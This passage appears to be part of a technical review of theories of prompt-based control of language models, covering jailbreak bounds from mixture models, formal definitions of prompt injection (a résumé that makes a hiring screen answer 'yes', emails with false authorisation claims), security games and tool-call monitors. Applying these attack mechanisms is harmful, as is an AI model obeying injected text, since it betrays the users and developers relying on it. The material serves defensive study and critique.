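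For longer endings, the condition is not sufficient. The published proof covers C = 6 and ℓ = 4, which requires finding two user tokens. It solves for each token as if the other were known, but does not show that both equations can hold at the same time.

There is a counterexample with only two tokens, 0 and 1. Let the chatbot reply 1 if x4 + x5 + x6 is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing x4 alone always changes the reply, so the condition holds. But if the window starts as six zeros, the chatbot repeats every token the user writes. The user can never make it answer 1 with 0, so the last four tokens are not controllable.

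### From tokens to meanings

Both theorems are about tokens, and Soatto and colleagues use a postulate to extend the result to meanings. Let F be the map from one state to a later one. They postulate that F is surjective but not injective on sentences, so that every sentence has an input that leads to it and some have several, and that F is effectively a bijection on meanings. By "effectively" they mean that prompt engineering can, with high probability, find the input for a wanted output within the context length. The postulate therefore assumes that such an input exists, which is most of what a proof of controllability was supposed to establish. The paper also doesn't derive the conditions on single tokens from this postulate.

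The part of the postulate about sentences can't be true of a deterministic model. There are finitely many windows of C tokens, and a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element cannot map two elements to the same one. With sampling, one input can lead to several outputs, so the postulate becomes possible. But "surjective" then means only that each output has a positive probability, which is too weak for control.

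The part about meanings implies that "What is two plus two?" and "What is one plus three?" have the same meaning under a bijection, because both lead to "Four". The paper postulates more generally that all sentences leading to a given target are equivalent, but human raters would be unlikely to group questions that way.

An attacker who writes the whole prompt only needs every meaning to have at least one prompt that leads to it, which is much more plausible than a bijection. If part of the prompt is imposed, the attacker needs a stronger condition, that some addition works with that particular text.

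Soatto and colleagues call the postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and say that testing it would take experiments that are not feasible. In their own experiments, they tested whether models can judge complete sentences as people do, using six sets of human preferences. On a sample of pairs rated for helpfulness, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 agreed with the human choice 75.0% of the time, compared with 52.0% for always giving the same answer and 75.5% for the best available reward model, a network trained to imitate such ratings. For harmlessness, the figures were 60.5%, 54.5% and 70.5%, respectively. With samples of at most 200 pairs, the evidence that GPT-3 recognised harmful answers is weak. None of these experiments tried to steer a model from one meaning to another.

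### Keeping a chatbot away from toxic meanings

If users can steer a chatbot, its designer can try to steer it too. Soatto and colleagues divide meaningful sentences into toxic and tame ones and measure safety by the number of turns an attacker needs to reach a toxic state. They argue that an attacker needs at least as many turns when the chatbot was trained on both kinds of text as when it was trained only on tame text, because training on both makes it better at recognising toxic states. Their comparison doesn't consider that training on toxic text may also make the chatbot more likely to produce it.

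The simplest defence is a classifier that blocks toxic sentences at the input and output. It is not expected to guarantee safety, because the boundary between toxic and non-toxic sentences is blurred and the block may come too late. A designer can act earlier by simulating continuations of an unfinished sentence, estimating how likely they are to end in a toxic state, and intervening before the conversation reaches that state.

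They also give the designer an input v of their own, such as a hidden instruction to be nice. The aim is to delay the attacker as long as possible while changing tame conversations as little as possible. For the cost of an intervention, they propose

(e^φ(x) − 1) × ‖F(x, u, v) − F(x, u, 0)‖²,

where φ(x) is about 1 for toxic states and 0 for tame ones. The first factor is zero when φ(x) is zero, so the formula puts no price on interfering with tame conversations, which is the reverse of the stated aim. Even with a better formula, they expect no tractable solution for current models without strong simplifications, such as linear dynamics.

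### Assumed and enforced restrictions

Bhargava and colleagues object that a theory confined to meaningful sentences leaves out unusual inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to apply to real systems. Users make typing errors and paste in broken text, and attackers can submit anything. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues more broadly criticized control theories of generative models, including this one, for often relying on impractical assumptions, but did not say which ones. Their own sampling method assumes only that the measured property has a limited range.

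Soatto and colleagues concede much of this. They write that gibberish takes a well-trained chatbot outside the distribution it learned from, which makes its reachable set unpredictable. They also warn that an attacker with unrestricted inputs could in theory extract the model's weights, and conclude that safe operation requires safeguards on both inputs and outputs.

The objection does little to weaken the claim that every meaning is reachable, because an attacker who can also use gibberish can still use every meaningful prompt. It weakens claims about safety much more. Even if no sequence of meaningful messages could make a chatbot toxic in fewer than five turns, a single line of gibberish might do it in one.

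A theorem that assumes meaningful prompts protects a system only if the system enforces that restriction, for example with a filter that rejects all other prompts before they reach the model. Otherwise, users can still write prompts that the theorem doesn't cover. *When control meets large language models* describes control with enforceable hard constraints and verifiable guarantees as largely unrealised. The survey includes one partial exception, LiSeCo, which acts on the model's activations instead of its prompts. It shifts the activations by the smallest amount that brings them into a region a trained classifier scores as acceptable. The guarantee applies to the classifier's score, so its reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy.

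*Taming AI Bots* defines meaningful sentences without setting a minimum segment length, so no filter can enforce its definition exactly. A real filter would have to use a measurable criterion, and the admissible inputs would be whatever passes. A proof that no meaningful prompt reaches a target would then protect the system only if every prompt that passes is meaningful. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish, and even a filter that wrongly accepted only one in a million of these would let through about 10^41.

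## Control of behaviour rather than exact wording

An attacker who wants a chatbot to insult a customer rarely cares which insult it writes. An insult may be very likely even if no particular wording is, so theorems about exact strings understate what such an attacker can achieve.

The target can instead be a set T of acceptable outputs. A more flexible choice is a *score*, a function B that rates every output from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The expected score after a prompt x is the average rating of the model's outputs, weighted by their probabilities. A set is the special case where B is −1 for outputs in T and 0 for all others. The expected score is then −P(T | x), so reaching T with probability θ means bringing the expected score down to −θ.

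An expected score of 0 may mean that every reply is neutral, or that half are very bad and half very good. A negative expected score is more informative because no rating is below −1. An expected score of −0.4, for example, means that at least 40% of replies have negative ratings. A high expected score does not rule out bad replies. If 99% of replies score +1 and 1% score −1, the average is 0.98, but an attacker who can try several hundred times will very probably get a bad reply.

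### A mixture of two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions some prompt brings a model's expected score down to that of its worst-behaved part. Their framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, rates single sentences on a trait such as politeness. It treats the model's distribution over sequences of sentences as a mixture:

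P(s) = α P−(s) + (1 − α) P+(s).

Here P− is an ill-behaved component, P+ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P− before any prompt. Sampling from the model without a prompt is equivalent to choosing P− with probability α, or P+ otherwise, and then drawing the whole text from the chosen component. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the components might correspond to different sources of training text.

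The theorem places two conditions on the components. After every possible prompt, P− must have an expected score of at most γ, a negative number. P− must also be *β-distinguishable* from P+. This condition uses the logarithm of the ratio of a sentence's probability under P− to its probability under P+, both given the preceding text. For each new sentence in a text generated by P−, this logarithm must average more than β, however long the text already is. The average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two components' predictions.

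If both conditions hold, then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε.

### How a prompt changes the weights

The mechanism is Bayes' rule, which here gives the probability that the bad author wrote a given text. After a prompt s, the weight of P− is

w(s) = α P−(s) / (α P−(s) + (1 − α) P+(s)).

The prompted model is again a mixture of the two components, with w(s) in place of α. Dividing w by 1 − w gives the odds in favour of P−:

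w(s) / (1 − w(s)) = α/(1 − α) × P−(s)/P+(s).

Each sentence in the prompt therefore multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that α is 0.001 and every sentence is e times as likely under P− as under P+. The odds start at 1 to 999. After three sentences, the weight of P− is about 0.02. After seven, the odds have been multiplied by e⁷, or about 1,097, and the weight is about 0.52. After ten, it is about 0.96.

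A likelihood ratio of e corresponds to β = 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound of Wolf and colleagues is 6.9 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 10.6, or eleven sentences. This is more than seven because the theorem guarantees an expected score within 0.1 of γ, while seven sentences give P− a weight of 0.52, which makes it only slightly more likely than P+. In this example, a direct calculation shows that ten sentences are enough.

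The bound depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Training can therefore make bad behaviour extremely rare in ordinary use without much lengthening the prompt that is guaranteed to produce it.

To prove that a suitable prompt exists, Wolf and colleagues consider texts sampled from P−. The average log ratio for texts of n sentences exceeds nβ, so at least one such text must have a log ratio above nβ. However, an attacker has no direct access to P−, and the proof doesn't include a method for finding the text.

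Under further conditions, the result also holds for models with additional defences. Instructions that a developer puts before the attacker's text shift the odds towards P+, so the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the chatbot's well-behaved replies have a similar effect.

A developer can also sample n replies and keep the one with the best score. Wolf and colleagues conclude that this adds only log(n)/β sentences to the bound, but they assume in their proof that every reply from P− is bad, which their definition doesn't require. Suppose that after every prompt, P− produces a sentence scoring +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its expected score is −0.8, yet the best of 100 replies will almost always score +1, even if P− has all the weight.

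### A component that stays bad

The strong assumption is that one component of the mixture has a fixed positive weight and stays bad after every prompt. The mixture alone assumes very little, because any distribution over texts can be split into two components. Bayesian updating follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it adds no assumption about how the network works.

If a model writes a bad sentence with probability 0.001 regardless of what came before, no prompt can make bad behaviour more likely. Such a model has no component that persistently writes bad sentences, because the probability of n bad sentences in a row is 0.001ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed weight α that the component could have. Wolf and colleagues' abstract states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework", and this model falls outside those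 limits.

The requirement that the components remain distinguishable is less important. They might become more alike as the prompt grows, for example because the good component also gives bad sentences a higher probability after many of them have appeared. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow the evidence per sentence to shrink in proportion to 1/n^η, where n is the length of the prompt so far and η is less than 1. The total evidence then still grows without limit, but more slowly. The table shows the effect when P− starts with a weight of 0.001.

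| Log ratio added by the i-th sentence | Sentences needed to raise the weight of P− above one half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 1/√i | 18 |
| 1/i | About 560 |
| 1/i² | Impossible, since the weight stays below 0.0052 |

The model in the last row is not safe, even though the weights hardly change. If the divergence between the components falls to zero on text written by the bad component, P−, then the good component, P+, continues that text almost exactly as P− would.

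A more general argument shows that a suitable prompt exists even without distinguishability. P(s) is never smaller than α P−(s), so the log ratio of P− to the whole model can never exceed log(1/α), however long the text. Spread over N sentences, this leaves an average divergence of at most log(1/α)/N per sentence. There must therefore be a text of fewer than N sentences after which the whole model's predictions are at least that close to those of P−. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates divergences to differences in probability, the expected scores then differ by at most

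√(2 log(1/α) / N).

With α = 0.001, N = 1,382 is enough to bring the difference below 0.1. Distinguishability with β = 1 reduces the prompt length guaranteed to suffice from more than a thousand sentences to eleven. Whether a suitable prompt exists still depends only on whether there is a bad component that keeps its weight and stays bad.

Some evidence suggests that prompts add information at a decreasing rate as they get longer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) examines how the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picks up a pattern from N examples in its prompt. The results fit an S-shaped curve in a power of N with an exponent below 1, which has the same form as the relaxed condition of Wolf and colleagues. If the exponent were one half, the required prompt length would grow with the square of log(1/α) instead of in proportion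 to it.

### A limit on prompt length

Real models accept only a limited amount of text, and developers can impose a tighter limit. Wolf and colleagues note that such a limit could protect a model in theory, since a smaller α requires a longer prompt. If the limit is below their bound, the theorem no longer guarantees that an attacker can succeed. The attacker might still succeed, because the bound is a length that suffices and a shorter prompt may also work.

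Guaranteeing safety would require an upper bound on how strongly any one sentence can favour P−. In the illustration, if no sentence could have a likelihood ratio above e, limiting prompts to three sentences would keep the weight of P− at or below 0.02. Distinguishability gives only a lower bound on the average, so one carefully chosen sentence could favour P− as strongly as many typical ones combined. The guarantee would also require P+ to remain well behaved after every permitted prompt. The theorem counts sentences of any length, so a token limit doesn't translate directly into a sentence limit.

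### Experiments with substitute components

Wolf and colleagues tested their framework on Llama 2 13B chat, an open chatbot from 2023. They could not extract the model's true components, so they fine-tuned a copy on statements showing the undesirable side of a trait and used this copy as P−. The main trait was agreeableness.

One experiment used the original chatbot as P+. Over ten samples of text written by the bad copy, the average divergence between the two models stayed high, which suggested a β of about 20. At that value, an average sentence would multiply the odds by roughly e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

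Another experiment treated the original chatbot as the whole mixture. As the chatbot was given more text from a bad copy, its predictions approached the copy's. A line fitted to the first three sentences gave log(1/α)/β ≈ 3, so the bad component should begin to dominate after about three sentences. Wolf and colleagues then sampled 32 replies after each sentence in ten prompts and labelled them by hand. The share of good replies fell at around the predicted length, and the chatbot's default instructions delayed the fall by about one sentence.

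Across the traits tested, estimates of log(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which puts α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. At such weights, ordinary use would almost never reveal the bad component. However, the estimates are for substitute components, and the formula behind them gives only an upper bound.

The experiments also show that the number of bad sentences alone doesn't determine the outcome. The chatbot resisted the bad text when it served as P+, but not when it served as the whole mixture. Wolf and colleagues formatted the text differently in the two experiments, and chose one of the formats because the chatbot resisted it. They also judged each reply only by its first sentence, so a reply that began badly counted as bad even if later sentences corrected it.

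The estimated β was about five times smaller for the version of Llama 2 without chat training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. These effects can offset each other, because the first lengthens the prompt guaranteed to produce bad behaviour and the second shortens it. If training made the bad component a billion times rarer, reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², but raised β from 1 to 5, the main term of the bound on the prompt's length, log(1/α)/β, would fall from 6.9 to 5.5 sentences.

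They also trained simple classifiers to separate good statements from bad ones using the internal activations of Llama models. Average accuracy over 100 traits was about 95%. This is weak evidence for the mixture, because a model needs to recognise bad statements both to refuse them and to imitate them.

### Later evidence for and against the mixture

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Bayesian formula predicts how models' responses change as they are given more examples. The formula gives each possible task a prior weight, and each example adds the same amount of evidence. They first trained small models on text from five known random processes. After they fitted the formula to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an average normalised error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian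 formulas.

The Bayesian formula had no clear advantage on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for the other formulas, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with Bayesian updating but don't prove that it occurs.

Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning is more directly relevant to safety. Tuning lowered the fitted prior weight of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt still brought them back. The mixture picture predicts this if training changes little besides the prior weights α. In the small models, however, heavier fine-tuning also changed what the model had learned about each process, so training can change more than the prior weights.

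*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concludes that it is not. The paper considers data whose order carries no information, such as patient outcomes in a drug trial. After seeing the outcomes of 50 patients, a Bayesian model should on average make the same prediction for patient 51 as for patient 100, even if it has to generate the outcomes in between itself. In experiments with synthetic data, models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings, and their predictions drifted as they generated more data.

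This result counts against models in which examples are independent once the component is known, such as the formula of Arora and colleagues. The drift does not refute the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, because that theorem allows each sentence to depend on all earlier ones.

More recent studies look for components inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature that responds strongly to prompts that try to change the chatbot's character. The feature detected such prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But some successful prompts don't depend on a change of character, such as those that present a request as historical research.

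*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activation along a direction associated with an "evil" character correlated with how strongly the model showed the matching behaviour. Successful prompts that fitted this character activated the direction strongly, while failed direct requests left it near its normal level. The models had been fine-tuned to have this character, sometimes with a hidden trigger, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary chatbots have such a character. Neither study tests the theorem's assumption that a model's distribution over whole texts contains a bad component with a fixed weight.

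### An attacker who can change only the phrasing

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) developed a statistical model with a much more restricted attacker. They divide a prompt into a *concept* (the information it asks about) and a *query* (the wording used to ask). The attacker may change the query but not the concept. Each concept has a fixed set of possible answers, some harmful and some safe. Rewording a request can change the probabilities of these answers but can't add new ones. If a change of wording does alter the set, Su and colleagues count part of that wording as belonging to the concept.

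The attacker's target is again a set. An attempt succeeds if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, which can be small because an attacker can ask repeatedly. The output distributions that meet this condition form the *harmful zone*, and the rest form the *safety zone*. Su and colleagues also define an ε-bounded attacker, whose rewording can move the model's output distribution at most a distance ε towards the harmful zone.

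Safety training doesn't always produce the same model, so they treat its result as a random draw from a range of models. They prove that, for a given harmful concept, an ε-bounded attacker can succeed against the resulting model with probability at least

1 − D × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Here n is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number a rises with the number of harmful answers. D is the highest density of the models that training can produce, relative to an even spread over all possible output distributions, in the part of the safety zone that the attacker can't escape from.

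For example, suppose 51 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Su and colleagues' approximate formula then gives a = −5.3. The bound is about 0.85 when D = 1, but when D = 7 it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. D can be much larger than 7, because a distribution over 1,001 answers has 1,000 dimensions, and confining the models to a region half as wide in every dimension would multiply their average density by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

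The theorem, headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", applies only when training does not concentrate models too strongly in very safe regions. Su and colleagues state this condition and argue that it is realistic, because there are far more ways to write a harmful answer than developers can match with safe examples. However, training can give a few refusals nearly all of the probability, even when many more harmful answers are possible.

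The proof also assumes much of the attacker's power. It counts a model as vulnerable if its output distribution lies within ε of the harmful zone, on the premise that some rewording can close that distance. The theorem doesn't show that such a rewording exists for any particular model, so applying it would require measuring how far rewording can move the model's output.

Su and colleagues also used their analysis to modify a standard method of safety training, so that it no longer holds the model close to its earlier answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and automated attacks, the average success rate of attacks was 42.0% with the standard method and 37.0% with the modified one. This result supports the change in training, but they did not measure ε or D, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

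## Control from one part of a longer prompt

Many applications build their prompts from several sources. An email assistant, for example, combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of incoming messages. An attacker who emails the user writes only one of these parts, and the rest is imposed text. This attacker can choose any wording, unlike the one Su and colleagues describe, but can place it only in the email.

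### A string inserted into a template

Let c be a prompt with a gap, and let c[u] be the full prompt once the attacker's string u fills the gap. A target T is reachable in the context c if P(T | c[u]) ≥ θ for some admissible u. This is the earlier definition of reachability, except that imposed text can now come before and after the input.

If the developer's instructions come first, the attacker's later text can't change how the transformer processes them. The model may still fail to follow the instructions, because it generates its answer after both texts and draws on both.

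As the earlier example with two sets of developer's instructions showed, it helps an attacker to know c before writing. If contexts follow some distribution, an attacker who sees each context before writing can achieve an average success probability of

average over c of [ max over u of P(T | c[u]) ].

An attacker who knows only the distribution must choose one string for all contexts, and can achieve at most

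max over u of [ average over c of P(T | c[u]) ].

The second number is never larger than the first, because no string does better in a context than the best string for that context. The following invented example has two equally likely contexts and three available strings.

| String | Success in context 1 | Success in context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| u2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
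| u3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The informed attacker uses u1 in context 1 and u2 in context 2, and succeeds 90% of the time. The uninformed attacker does best with u3, which is not the best string in either context, and succeeds 60% of the time.

Most attackers probably know something about the rest of the prompt, but not all of it. For example, a job applicant may know that a company screens résumés with a language model but not how the developer worded the question. This knowledge narrows the distribution of contexts but leaves more than one possible.

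### Prompt injection as a second task

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection in terms of two tasks, each consisting of an instruction and data. The *target task* is the one the user wants done, and the *injected task* is one the attacker chooses. A prompt injection attack modifies the data of the target task so that the application carries out the injected task instead.

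In their main example, a hiring manager uses an application to ask a model whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a software library. The instruction is to answer yes or no, and the data is the text of the applicant's résumé. An applicant without the experience wants a "yes" anyway, so the injected task is to print "yes".

The applicant controls the résumé but not the question. Liu and colleagues also assume the uninformed attacker described above, who doesn't know the wording of the instruction, whether it includes worked examples, or which model the application uses.

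The output alone doesn't always show whether an attack has succeeded. If the applicant has four years of experience, "yes" is the right output for both tasks. A test of prompt injection therefore needs cases in which the two tasks require different outputs.

An applicant could also lie about having five years of experience. The model would probably answer "yes", but the lie would not be prompt injection under this definition, because the application would still accomplish the target task, though on false data. The two cases are the same in terms of reachability, because in both the applicant has found a text that produces the wanted answer. A defence that only stops the application from switching tasks would not prevent the lie from working.

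Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on prompt injection, divide the context into three parts, ⟨s, m, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, m is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments such as web pages, documents and the outputs of tools. An injection is *direct* if the attacker's text is in m, in which case the attacker is the user, and *indirect* if it is in d. A fixed judge decides whether the model's response meets the attacker's objective. For strings of k tokens, the attacker seeks

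sup over u in V^k of P(the judge accepts the response to c[u]).

The supremum is a maximum because V^k is finite. The formula treats c as fixed, so it gives the success probability of the best string for one context. However, Damianakis and Psounis assume that the attacker knows only the category of the application's system prompt, such as chatbot or agent, and not its exact text. The formula is therefore an upper limit on the success probability of the attacker they describe, who must choose a string that works well on average over the possible contexts.

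Prompt injection overrides the instructions of a developer or user, so it can't occur when there are none. It differs from jailbreaking, which attacks the model's own safety training. A shop's chatbot that recommends a competitor may have broken the developer's rules without writing anything the model was trained to refuse. The text that a prompt injection aims to produce can therefore be harmless in any other setting.

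### A security game for an AIOracle

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) propose a more general definition of security. Cryptographers often define security through a game between an adversary and a fixed procedure. A system is secure if no efficient adversary can win much more often than some baseline.

The system in this game is an *AIOracle*, which has two phases. LEARN builds a model from data in one or more rounds, and INFER takes the model, a prompt and a context, and returns a result. "Prompt" here means only the user's request, while the context includes the system prompt, retrieved data and tool outputs. A predicate φ is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context. Villa and colleagues assume that no program can compute φ.

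They first define *completeness*, which is meant to describe how well the system works when nobody interferes. The procedure trains the model, and then an algorithm B that can't see the model picks a prompt and a context. The system is p-complete if, for every efficient B, the result satisfies φ with probability at least p.

In the security game, an adversary takes the place of B. A set called ATK lists the adversary's capabilities:

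| Capability | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|
| See the model | Inspect the model that a given training round produces |
| Inject during learning | Replace the data for a given training round |
| Inject during inference | Choose the context |
| Black-box access | Run the final model on chosen inputs before making the attempt that counts |

The adversary always chooses the final prompt, and wins if the result violates φ. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The adversary's advantage is

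P(the adversary wins) − (1 − p).

The system is ε-secure for a given ATK and ψ if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε. For example, if p = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, an efficient adversary can make the system fail at most 7% of the time.

The definition of completeness covers every efficient B, including one that always submits a known attack. If that attack works 40% of the time, the system is at most 0.6-complete, so the baseline already allows for a 40% failure rate. The system could then have an ε close to zero and still fail in 40% of attacks. A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without the completeness level p. The definition would match the description of completeness better if it limited B to the requests and contexts of ordinary users.

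The game also gives the adversary more control than the job applicant, who writes only the résumé. An adversary who can inject during inference chooses the whole context and the prompt. A proof of security in the game would cover the applicant too, as long as the adversary can generate realistic versions of the other parts. But an adversary might win with a question that no hiring manager would ask, so a win in the game doesn't show that the applicant could succeed.

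Since no program can compute φ, nobody can fully automate the game. The game is mainly useful in proofs about how to build a system from parts. Villa and colleagues consider a design in which one AIOracle proposes a result and another accepts or rejects it. They state that if each is complete and secure for its own criterion, the combination is complete and secure for both criteria together. But the combination returns an empty result when the second AIOracle rejects a proposal, so it can be complete only if the first proposes acceptable results often enough, or if φ counts an empty result as valid.

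### Instructions and data in one vector space

The game leaves open whether any model can be secure in this sense. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that models of the usual design can't offer a perfect guarantee. They consider prompts made of trusted instructions s followed by untrusted text u. Their theorem is about outputs they call control-authoritative, such as decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory.

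They define *semantic-faithful control* as the requirement that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always give these outputs the same probabilities. For example, whether the model refuses may depend on the meaning of u but not on its spelling or encoding.

The theorem applies to systems in which trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same network, no tamper-proof mechanism separates their effects, and that network produces the control outputs.

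The network can't always tell which source a vector came from. Let TV be the total variation distance between the distributions of vectors from trusted and untrusted text, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible test has an error rate of

½ (1 − TV).

For example, when TV = 0.9, the best test is wrong 5% of the time. A token such as "the" has the same initial vector in both texts, so the distributions of initial vectors must overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions in later layers also overlap.

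Untrusted text also affects the computation that produces the control outputs. Attention adds together a contribution from each part of the prompt, as in the theorem of Bhargava and colleagues. A model could not use the untrusted part if its attention gave that part no weight.

Finally, the same meaning can be written in infinitely many ways, or at least far too many to list. Training covers only finitely many of them, and correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism that works only inside the shared network can guarantee perfect semantic-faithful control for all prompts.

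The argument shows that training examples can't prove a model has this property, but not that every model lacks it. In the last step of the proof, Pant and colleagues conclude that the requirement fails for some pair of texts, but this doesn't follow. For example, a transformer with a limited context window could authorise a tool only if the developer's instructions begin with a particular token. Attention would still give the untrusted text a small weight, but a later layer could round the result to exactly 0 or 1, so the untrusted text would have no effect on the authorisation. An analysis of the weights could prove this for every prompt, which tests couldn't, much as the linear programme of Grivas and colleagues can prove a token unreachable without trying any prompts.

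Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model could satisfy the requirement and still obey every instruction in a résumé, however the applicant wrote it. If a change of spelling raised a model's probability of refusing from 0.998 to 0.999, the model would violate the requirement even though no attacker had gained anything. Pant and colleagues state as a corollary that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible within the shared network, but this needs a further argument connecting the two properties.

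The evidence for overlap in later layers is weak. Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with user messages in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found a maximum mean discrepancy between 0.61 and 0.91 in the five layers they examined. They interpret these values as substantial overlap, but this statistic can be low even for distributions that don't overlap.

Pant and colleagues also tested this model and Mistral 7B Instruct with five kinds of injected text. Both models refused every harmful request, although the length and wording of their answers changed. The researchers acknowledge that these changes don't strictly violate their requirement, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

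The theorem doesn't apply to designs that enforce the separation. These include separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from being used to compute control outputs, and an external program that decides which tool calls to allow. Pant and colleagues recommend limiting the damage an attack can do and combining several imperfect defences. They claim only that defences inside the shared network can't give a perfect guarantee.

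### The same evidence in honest and hostile contexts

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to decide which claims in the data to treat as true. Suppose someone emails an agent (a program that lets a language model take actions) to request a travel refund, and writes that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false.

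Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this into a simple theorem. It assumes two possible situations. An action is appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other, where an attacker has produced the unverified part of the evidence. Everything the agent can observe, including its memory and the results of any checks, is the same in both. The agent must then take the action with the same probability p in both situations, so

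P(acting in the attack) + P(not acting in the legitimate case) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two error probabilities is therefore ½ or more. An agent that falls for the attack only 10% of the time blocks the legitimate request 90% of the time.

The agent can still be right much more than half the time. If only one in a thousand such emails is an attack, an agent that always acts is wrong in 0.1% of cases. Whether it should act also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly paying a refund is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, paying is better on average, but if it is 10,000 times as bad, refusing is better. An attacker who notices that the agent always pays can also send more emails, which raises the proportion of attacks.

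This result depends mainly on the assumption that the evidence is identical in the two situations. If the evidence differs, the lowest possible sum of the error probabilities is 1 − TV, where TV is now the distance between the two distributions of evidence. This is twice the error rate given by the formula of Pant and colleagues when it is applied to everything the agent can observe instead of the vectors inside a network. Training cannot bring the sum below this limit, but evidence that distinguishes the situations better can lower the limit.

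Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they don't prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which standard determines whether an action is appropriate. A cryptographic signature, a question to the user or a check against the company's records can let the agent tell the situations apart. The argument doesn't rule out these defences, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect each to cover only some of the claims an attacker could make.

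Current models also make mistakes that the theorem doesn't explain. In one experiment, LLaMA-3.3-70B read emails claiming that the user had already authorised a reply. When the user had asked only for a task such as a summary, the model still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases. When the user really had authorised replies, it failed to send one in 2.3% of cases. The two error rates add up to 56.3%, whereas they would add up to 100% if the model couldn't distinguish the two situations. The model could have avoided both errors, because the user's own instructions showed which situation it was in. A version with extra training against prompt injection sent unauthorised replies more often, in 88.2% of cases.

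### Limits on what the system may do

A developer can restrict the attacker's input, for example by rewriting it before the model sees it, or restrict what the system can do in response. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a theorem about the second approach for agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read any untrusted text. A trusted program, the monitor, then allows or denies each tool call.

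Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The first agent is *relatively secure* if anything an attacker can learn from it about the user's data is something the attacker could also learn from the reference agent.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gets the calendar by injecting an instruction instead of asking for a meeting. This is a successful attack under the definition of Liu and colleagues. It isn't a leak under Dongol's definition, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. If the injection made the assistant send a password reset code, that would be a leak, since no email would make the reference agent send it.

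The theorem concerns a *fence*, a rule by which the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With a fence, every plan is relatively secure, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. Dongol verified the theorem with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

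The fence works even if the model can't separate instructions from data. The model may still produce the tool call the attacker wants, but the monitor blocks it, so the attacker controls the model's text without getting the call executed.

This security makes an assistant less useful. If it loses the ability to send email when it opens a message, it can't reply to that message. The definition of relative security doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent loses the same ability. A monitor that denied every call would also count as secure. In the refund example, withdrawing the payment tool means setting p to zero, which blocks all claims, whether true or false.

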